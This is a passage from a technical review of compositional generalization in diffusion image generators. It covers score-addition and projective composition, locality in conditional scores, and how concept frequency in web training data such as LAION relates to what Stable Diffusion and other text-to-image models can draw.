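| Energy, Hamiltonian with Metropolis test | 91.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

The better samplers helped with every number of cubes, including one. With one cube, the rule reduces to the ordinary conditional score, so there is no mismatch to correct. Accuracy also fell by about a fifth between one cube and five, with both ordinary sampling and the best sampler. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from more accurate sampling in general, and the table doesn't show that the mismatch caused the errors with several cubes.

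The extra steps can make generation take five times as long, and the energy networks double the memory and computation. Neither can help if the distributions don't overlap, and Du and colleagues show an example of this where their sampler fails too.

### When the simple sum is exact

Lack of overlap is common in tests of new combinations. Suppose one model draws a single object in the lower left of an empty scene and another draws a single object in the upper right. Someone who combines them wants both objects, but a picture with two objects has probability zero under each model and, according to the formula, under the combination too.

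*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines success differently. It assigns each condition an aspect of the picture to control, such as the pixels around one location. A distribution is a projective composition if each of these aspects has the same distribution as it does under its own condition. The whole picture can then be unlike anything in either model's training data.

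They also replace the unconditional distribution in the rule with a background distribution $p_b$, which the experimenter can choose:

$$s_b(x)+\sum_{i}\bigl[s_i(x)-s_b(x)\bigr]$$

The sum is guaranteed to be correct if the pixels divide into separate groups, one for each condition and one for the rest, such that:

- Under condition $i$, the pixels in group $i$ are independent of all the others.
- In the background distribution, all the groups are independent of each other.
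- Outside group $i$, pictures under condition $i$ look just like the background.

Dividing $p_i$ by $p_b$ then cancels everything outside group $i$, so each bracket changes only its own pixels. Noise acts on every pixel separately, so independent groups remain independent at every noise level. The noised product is therefore the same as the product of the noised densities, and the ordinary sampler works without extra steps. The two Gaussians violate these conditions because both act on the same number.

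Bradley and colleagues tested this on CLEVR pictures by combining up to nine locations.

| Pictures for each condition | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at a fixed location | Empty scenes | Works for several objects, then gets worse |
| One object at a fixed location | One object at a random location | Fails, often with no object at all |
| One object at a fixed location and up to four elsewhere | One to five objects at random locations | Can exceed five objects, with visible flaws |

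The first setting meets the conditions except for shadows and objects that hide each other. The second uses the same conditional pictures but takes the unconditional distribution as its background, as in Liu and colleagues' rule. In that distribution, an object in one place rules out objects anywhere else, so the groups of pixels are not independent.

A small calculation shows how much the background matters. Let condition $i$ set the $i$-th of $n$ numbers to 1 and the others to 0, plus some Gaussian noise. Combining all $n$ conditions should set every number to 1. Among points where all the numbers are equal, the most probable value is 1 with an all-zero background, but $1/n$ with the unconditional distribution as the background. With four conditions, the second result is like drawing four objects, each at a quarter of its strength.

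The third setting copies the one in which Liu and colleagues succeeded. When pictures are already cluttered, an object in one place gives little information about the other places, and the unconditional distribution is close to an independent background. This explains why their rule worked on CLEVR even though the general argument for it does not cover pictures outside the training distribution.

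Color conditions can overlap. Bradley and colleagues trained a network on pictures of one square, in one of four places, with its color as the condition. Adding the scores for red and blue produced a red square and a blue one, but adding the scores for red and yellow produced only a yellow square. Pure red and pure blue use different color channels, while yellow uses both the red and green channels.

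The failure with yellow comes from sampling. Bradley and colleagues prove that the combination is still correct at zero noise if some smooth, reversible change of coordinates would separate the conditions, even if that change is unknown. But the ordinary sampler is guaranteed to reach this distribution only if the change is a rotation or reflection, because other changes distort the noise. They also prove that the combined distribution can change abruptly as the noise falls, even when each component changes smoothly. The extra steps of Du and colleagues may not be enough in such cases, and a sampler with similar correction steps also failed on the CLEVR colors.

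Generating the blue triangle from the two-by-two grid is harder than adding a second object, because color and shape control the same pixels. The training set has no blue triangles, so the exact score for "triangle" describes only red triangles and the exact score for "blue" describes only blue circles, and these two sets share no pictures. Red circles would be a better background than the whole training set, because one bracket would then change only the shape and the other only the color. With that choice, the rule becomes the formula from *Compositional Risk Minimization* that derives a fourth combination from three, but this does not show that the sampler can reach the result.

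### Training the conditions to be independent

Another way to deal with entangled conditions is to change the training. *CoInD* (2025) argues that standard conditional diffusion models fail at logical combinations of attributes because they violate the independence relations of the process that produced the data. They learn the wrong distribution for each attribute. For example, a model might generate only red triangles when conditioned on "triangle". *CoInD* proposes a training objective that explicitly enforces conditional independence between the attributes.

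Enforcing it for all attributes jointly would be expensive, so the method settles for independence between pairs. For two conditions, independence given the picture means that

$$s(x\mid c_1,c_2)-s(x\mid c_1)-s(x\mid c_2)+s(x)=0$$

This uses the score-sum rule as a requirement on the network instead of a way to sample. In principle, one can check the requirement for "blue" and "triangle" without a picture of a blue triangle, which isn't possible with the usual loss. But someone has to decide in advance that the attributes are independent, because the training pictures can't establish that.

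### One model that draws more objects than it has seen

Score addition works well for separate locations because each condition affects only its own part of the picture. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley examines whether a single network that receives all the requested locations at once could work the same way internally.

The paper defines a local conditional score as one where the value at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels, usually nearby ones, and on the relevant conditions. If the network computes such a score, the pixels around one requested location are handled the same way whether the picture has three objects or seven, so that patch matches what the network saw in training even though the picture as a whole does not.

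Bradley proves that this property holds exactly when the pixels fall into separate groups that are independent of each other and each depend on one condition. If they do, the log-density is a sum with one term per group, so its gradient at a pixel involves only that pixel's group. Conversely, if changing a pixel in one group never affects the score in another, the log-density must be a sum of separate terms, which makes the groups independent. The theorem describes the correct score for such data, but a network trained on a few objects can fit its training pictures in many other ways.

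To find out when networks learn the local rule, Bradley trained three U-Nets on the same CLEVR pictures of one to three objects, changing only how the label gave the locations. The first label was a grid over the picture that gave the number of objects in each cell. The second used the same grid but marked only one object, chosen at random. The third was a list of coordinates in random order, with ten slots.

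The table shows how many objects each network could draw at requested locations, including networks trained on other numbers of objects. The last two rows come from a later intervention.

| Label and network | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with all objects | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid with one object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List with all objects | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid with one object, local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |
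| List with all objects, local network | not tested | 9 | not tested |

These limits are generous because a network only had to succeed sometimes at each number of objects up to its limit, so the first network may not have drawn seven objects reliably.

Even so, the labels made a large difference. The local rule may be easier to learn from a grid because each cell always refers to the same part of the picture, whereas a slot in the list can refer to any part. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately. Training on single objects was not enough for any of the three ordinary networks, presumably because those pictures never showed two objects together.

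The network that saw only one marked object per picture was trained with the same kind of labels as the earlier CLEVR experiments. When its training pictures contained one to five objects, the network could handle only three marked locations at once. In the CLEVR experiments, adding separately conditioned scores after similar training could produce more than five objects. The two papers judged success differently, but the contrast suggests that such a network can learn to place each object and still fail to use several locations together.

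### Does locality cause the generalization?

Bradley measured how strongly the score at a given pixel responded to other pixels and to each requested location. In the successful grid network, it responded mainly to nearby pixels and, at high noise, to nearby locations. The network with one marked object was local in its use of pixels but not of locations, and the list network was local in neither. At low noise, all three networks made little use of the locations and only cleaned up local detail. This suggests that the networks set object positions early in denoising.

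Across a wider set of models, each measured early, midway and late in training, those that used their conditions more locally could again exceed the number of objects in their training pictures by more. In some models, the two properties developed together. But this correlation can't show which property produces the other. The theorem already ties local scores to the right kind of distribution, so a model that places objects correctly and independently should look local when measured.

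The last two rows of the table show a more direct test. Bradley kept the training data and labels of the two failing networks but changed the architecture so that it could only compute local conditional scores. For networks trained on one to three objects, this raised the limit from two to nine with the grid that marked one object, and from three to nine with the list. Even when trained on pictures of single objects, the local network reached five.

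This shows that locality is sufficient to produce the generalization in these scenes, but not that the ordinary grid network succeeded for the same reason. A useful test would be to make that network less local, without harming its performance on one to three objects, and see whether it still generalizes.

The intervention also builds in the assumption that an object's location affects only the pixels around it, which suits this task. That assumption does not hold for the number labels in Jeong and colleagues' counting experiments, because the total number of objects depends on the whole picture.

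Color labels have no location either. Bradley found that a network trained on pictures of one to five objects, with their colors as the condition, could handle up to seven colors. If a local rule explains that result, it must operate on the network's internal features rather than on neighboring pixels. The theory allows this, but the network must then also learn features that keep the conditions separate. The blue triangle also requires such features, because no division of the pixels can separate its color from its shape.

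## Whether the patterns hold in large text-to-image models

Researchers can't withhold a combination from a text-to-image model already trained on billions of web images. For a few open models, they can instead search the training captions, count how often a concept or combination occurs, and check whether the model draws the common ones better. Most of this work uses versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, whose training images come from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

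### How many pictures of one person

The small models could use a rare color or shape only after training on enough pictures of it, but it was unclear whether the threshold depended on the number of pictures or their share of the training set. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated similar thresholds for faces and art styles in Stable Diffusion. They chose four groups of 400 names with widely varying numbers of training images. For each name, they generated 1,000 pictures and used a recognition network to measure how closely these resembled the real ones. They then sorted the names by number of training images and used an algorithm to find where the resemblance first jumped.

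| Model | Size of training set | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

These thresholds are tiny shares of the training data. For celebrities, the threshold of 364 images is about 0.000016 percent of the 2.3 billion training images. In the small models of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, accuracy dropped when the share fell below about 1 percent, which would be 23 million images here. The threshold share therefore doesn't carry over from those models to Stable Diffusion. A fixed number of images doesn't quite fit either, because the thresholds were 1.2 to 1.7 times as high for version 2.1, whose training set was 2.5 times as large. Verma and colleagues suspect that version 2.1's different text encoder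 caused the increase.

The study compares different people rather than varying the number of training images for one person, so other differences between those people can distort the result. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception because the model imitated her well, yet the researchers had found only 172 images under that name. They then found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". The model imitated another celebrity poorly despite 706 images, but only 6 of those showed her alone. A group photograph with one name in the caption doesn't show which face the name belongs to, much as some of the small training sets didn't show which number controlled which concept.

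The algorithm also assumes that there is a jump, so it could report one even where the rise is gradual. As a check, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom were above the estimated threshold. Their judgments agreed with the threshold in 82.5 percent of cases.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a steady trend instead of a threshold. They compared the scores of 24 text-to-image models on many concepts with the number of training images that showed each concept and named it in the caption. The average score rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in that number. Both results could be right, because the average over many concepts would rise smoothly if each concept had its own threshold, with some needing a hundred images and others a million.

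The main measure for these models was an aesthetic score, which rates how attractive a picture is, not how well it matches the prompt. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for human ratings and for an automatic measure of that match. They counted single concepts, so their counts don't show whether a model can combine two familiar concepts in a new way.

### Common and rare relations

The most direct evidence on combinations comes from Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*. They used a parser to find groups of subject, verb and object in LAION captions, such as "dog, chase, ball", and selected 769 whose counts in those captions varied widely. These included swapped versions, such as a ball chasing a dog. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated one picture for each, and five people rated how well it matched the prompt. The researchers rescaled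 the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and counted an average above 0.75 as a success.

They first looked at relations whose swapped version did not occur in the captions. A tenfold increase in a relation's count raised its predicted rating by 0.31, and 18 of the 26 relations with more than 100 examples succeeded. The correlation between count and rating was 0.42, so the count alone accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

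When the requested relation had a count of zero, the pictures were mostly poor. The swapped relation's count made no significant difference, although the circle model's fallback on a trained combination might suggest that the model would do worst when the swapped relation was very common. How often the words played the same roles in other captions mattered more. Ratings were lower when the requested subject usually appeared as an object, and higher when the requested object usually appeared as one. A ball chasing a dog seems to be hard for the model mainly because balls are usually the object in captions, whatever the verb.

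This affects what counts as a familiar concept value. A model's training images may include many balls but none in which a ball performs an action. Generating a ball that chases a dog then requires a new value as well as a new pairing, which also made the task harder for the small models.

The counts are rough because the parser found such a relation in only about 10 percent of the captions. A count of zero therefore doesn't prove that the relation was absent from the training set. Common relations may also be easier to draw for reasons unrelated to their frequency.

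### Seeing every object in every position

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the importance of roles in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*. They started with failures of DALL·E 3, which repeatedly drew the wrong picture when common objects and a common relation formed an uncommon combination. To find the cause, they trained their own models from scratch on small sets of captioned pictures. Their results are therefore not evidence about web-trained models, but the setup is closer to those models than one that uses numerical labels.

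In the first experiment, each picture showed one icon above another, with a caption such as "a cup is on top of a book". The researchers describe a training set by two quantities. Completeness is the share of objects that appear at least once in a given position. Balance measures how evenly each object is divided between the two positions. If an object is at the top in a fraction $q$ of its pictures, its balance is

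$$-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This is 1 for an even split and about 0.72 for an 80–20 split. The balance of a training set is the average of this value over its objects.

Models trained on complete and balanced sets drew all the unseen combinations correctly, even though these sets covered a small share of the possible combinations. When some objects never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy stayed below 100 percent, even when the sets covered more combinations. Sethi and colleagues had found that different combinations matter more than extra copies. In the icon experiment, it also mattered which combinations the set included.

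A caption can describe the same picture as "a cup on top of a book" or "a book at the bottom of a cup," so the researchers could vary how often an object was the grammatical subject without changing the pictures. Uneven captions mostly delayed success on unseen combinations, while uneven pictures often prevented it.

The second experiment used at most 308 photographs, each showing two objects side by side, with 15 kinds of object in all. Each training set below contained about half of the possible combinations.

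| Objects seen in each position (%) | Balance (%) | Unseen combinations correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 63 | 18.8 |
| 80 and 73 | 77 | 19.5 |
| 87 and 87 | 75 | 25.9 |
| 100 and 100 | 73 | 10.2 |
| 100 and 100 | 88 | 28.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 48.6 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that completeness and balance consistently help. The table supports this for balance, but the lowest score came from a complete training set with uneven positions, so showing every object in both positions was evidently not enough. The most common error was drawing the right objects in the wrong order.

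### In what order do large models learn?

In the small experiments, models learned some concepts before others and learned new combinations last. Testing for this order in a large model would require saving copies throughout its training and scoring each copy separately on objects, colors and relations. The studies of web-trained models above scored released models instead. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, includes an analysis of early training stages, but that analysis covers the relationship between image quality and diversity.

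The later versions of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 continued the training of earlier ones, but Verma and colleagues found almost the same threshold for politicians in all five. In the small models, by contrast, further training often made a rare combination possible. This comparison is weak because the later versions trained on a more selective set of images, which may have contained few of the rare faces.

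The failures that Lovering and Pavlick show suggest that as a relation becomes more common in the training data, models start to include both the subject and the object before they get the relation right. In five of six failed pictures of relations with at most three training examples, either the subject or the object was missing. In six failures on common relations, the subject always appeared, the object appeared four times, and the relation was right twice. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that small transformers learned shapes before relations. But the evidence is only twelve pictures, and having more examples of a relation is not the same as training for longer. Part of the order is also unavoidable, because a picture can't show a relation between two things if one of them is missing.

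### Making a failed request work

Park and colleagues' circle models could draw a combination under an intervention before they could draw it from an ordinary prompt. If large models also have hidden capabilities, it should sometimes be possible to get a combination they fail to draw by changing the method of eliciting it and leaving the weights unchanged. Several methods have done this.

One way to generate a rare concept is to start from a more common one. In *Rare-to-Frequent*, Dongmin Park and colleagues (2024) use a language model to find a frequent concept related to the rare one, then use that concept to guide part of the denoising process. For a hairy frog, for example, the process could begin with a hairy animal and switch to the frog later. They report that this improves rare combinations considerably without retraining. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt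 Generation* (2025) also moves from frequent prompts to rare ones and reports more accurate pictures with several diffusion models. It leaves compositional and unseen concepts to future work.

*DCR* (2026) steers the image away from a common alternative to what the prompt describes. It builds on the observation that requests such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night often produce something more usual, much as a request for a small blue circle produced a small red one. The method removes the unusual part of the prompt to find out what the model would draw by default, then suppresses the parts of the guidance that lead to that default. This doesn't contradict *Rare-to-Frequent*, because the common alternative there, a hairy animal, keeps the unusual property and changes the object, whereas an ordinary beach keeps the object and loses the property.

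Changing the initial random noise can also help. According to *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), some seeds give significantly more accurate counts and spatial layouts than others. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models* uses a few reference pictures to select a seed that produces a rare concept correctly.

Hidden capabilities would explain all of these results, but there are other explanations. The combination may have been in the training data. Pictures of snowy beaches are rare but do exist, so the model could have learned the combination from examples and still draw it unreliably. Trying more seeds sometimes works just because the model gets more attempts. A model that succeeds with 5 percent of seeds will produce at least one correct picture in 20 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Some seeds may work better for many prompts, but that shows only that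 success depends on the starting noise.

The methods also add information. The language model identifies which common concept resembles the rare one, and the reference pictures show what the image model failed to draw. Switching prompts halfway through sampling lets the sampling procedure do part of the combining, as adding separate scores does.

*All Seeds Are Not Equal* also provides stronger evidence: fine-tuning the model on pictures it had generated from reliable seeds further improved its accuracy. The model can therefore improve by learning from its own successes. This resembles the proposed second phase, in which a model learns to connect an ordinary prompt to an ability it already has. However, the selection of reliable seeds still determines which of its pictures the model learns to imitate.

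The two-phase account's central claim is about when the ability appears, and none of these studies shows that. The small models would allow a better test. One could start with a request for a large blue circle, switch to a small blue one during denoising, and repeat this on copies of the model saved before and after the turn in its learning path. The switch is probably revealing an existing ability if it works only after the turn, but probably supplying the ability if it also works well before the turn.

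### Eight models and a red circle

Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models with simple prompts. They asked for one to ten red circles on a white background, or for a circle in one of nine positions or one of six sizes. To test rotation, they asked for an arrow pointing in one of eight compass directions. They scored the images with fixed rules that allowed sizes to be off by up to 25 percent and angles by up to 22.5°, but required count and position to match exactly.

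FLUX.2 klein counted best, with 58.0 percent correct, followed by Shuttle 3 with 49.2 and FLUX.1 Krea with 41.0. PixArt-α, PixArt-Σ and HunyuanDiT scored between 30 and 33 percent. The table shows the results of the other three tests in percent.

| Model | Position | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.5 | 24.6 | 16.4 |
| SDXL | 15.7 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| PixArt-α | 11.1 | 31.7 | 13.8 |
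| PixArt-Σ | 11.1 | 26.7 | 13.8 |
| HunyuanDiT | 11.1 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| Shuttle 3 | 61.2 | 16.7 | 31.7 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32.2 | 20.0 | 35.6 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89.4 | 16.7 | 74.4 |

No model followed the requested size. The highest score was 31.7 percent, but a model that always drew a circle half as wide as the picture would score 33 percent if the six sizes were evenly spaced. The change in the drawn diameter is more informative than the score. When the requested diameter grew by 10 percent of the picture's width, the drawn diameter grew by only 0.1 to 0.8 percent of that width. Similarly, a model that always put the circle in the same place would score 11.1 percent on position, which is exactly what three of the models scored.

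The small models drew familiar sizes perfectly, but their labels gave the exact radius. Web captions seldom describe how much of the picture an object fills, so large text-to-image models may never have learned to connect such phrases with sizes. If so, their failure would resemble the one Park and colleagues produced by masking the color word in captions.

FLUX.2 klein scored 89 percent on position, so not all large models have such weaknesses. The reason for the difference is unclear from the table, because the models differ in training data, text encoders and size. The table also provides little evidence about new combinations, because the test didn't compare the requests with the models' training captions. Sethi and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with those of their small models, because the tolerances and requested values differ.

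### What prevents a direct test

The developers of most newer models do not publish their training sets, so the evidence on frequency comes mainly from models released in 2022. Outside researchers cannot check whether the findings hold for the models that now score best. Verma and colleagues studied most of the models with available training data and do not claim that their thresholds apply to others.

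Counting how often a concept appears in the training images is difficult even when the training set is public. Verma and colleagues found that a person or art style named in a caption appeared in only about 60 percent of the corresponding images, and about a quarter of the images they tried to download were no longer available. Researchers also cannot prove from captions that a combination of concepts never occurred.

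Concepts in web captions also occur together in patterns that nobody chose. Rare pairs often have rare parts, so a failure could come from either. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) separates the two with pointwise mutual information:

$$\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The numerator is the share of captions that contain both words, and the denominator is the share expected if the words occurred independently. The value is 0 when a pair is as common as chance predicts and negative when it is rarer. Comparing pairs with equally common words but different values would isolate the effect of the pairing. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the frequency of individual objects predicted how well CLIP handled combinations of objects that never occurred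 together in training. But CLIP had to match pictures with captions, and drawing a combination may be harder than recognizing it.

The text encoder is a further complication because it usually has its own training data. A combination missing from the image generator's training set may still be in the encoder's. The encoder can also lose information before it reaches the generator. Chang and colleagues trained probes to predict each object's intended position from the encoded caption. With CLIP, the probes worked only on the captions they had trained on, while with T5 they were almost perfect on new ones. If a model with a CLIP encoder draws an astronaut riding a horse instead of a horse riding an astronaut, the encoded caption may not have given the image network usable information about which one should be riding.

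Finally, most large evaluations rely on automatic judges, which also make mistakes. In Chang and colleagues' tests of left and right, CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture fits its caption, was correct only 37 percent of the time. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenEval 2* that a fixed judge can also become less reliable as image generators improve. For example, the original GenEval benchmark's judge rejected 227 pictures made with *EPIC* (2026), a method for steering image generators, but GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 checked only the rejected pictures, so it could not find any that the first judge had wrongly accepted.

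Okawa and colleagues presented their results as hypotheses to test in larger models. Sethi and colleagues write that it remains open how far their findings apply to natural images, and they recommend curating data for better coverage only if larger models behave the same way. When they made their own pictures somewhat more realistic by adding textured backgrounds, shading and varied colors, accuracy on sizes outside the training range fell from 77 to 57 percent, while accuracy on positions hardly changed.

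A direct test would train the same large model several times on web data, each time with a different number of images of one concept or combination. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding a single threshold this way would cost about $10 million.
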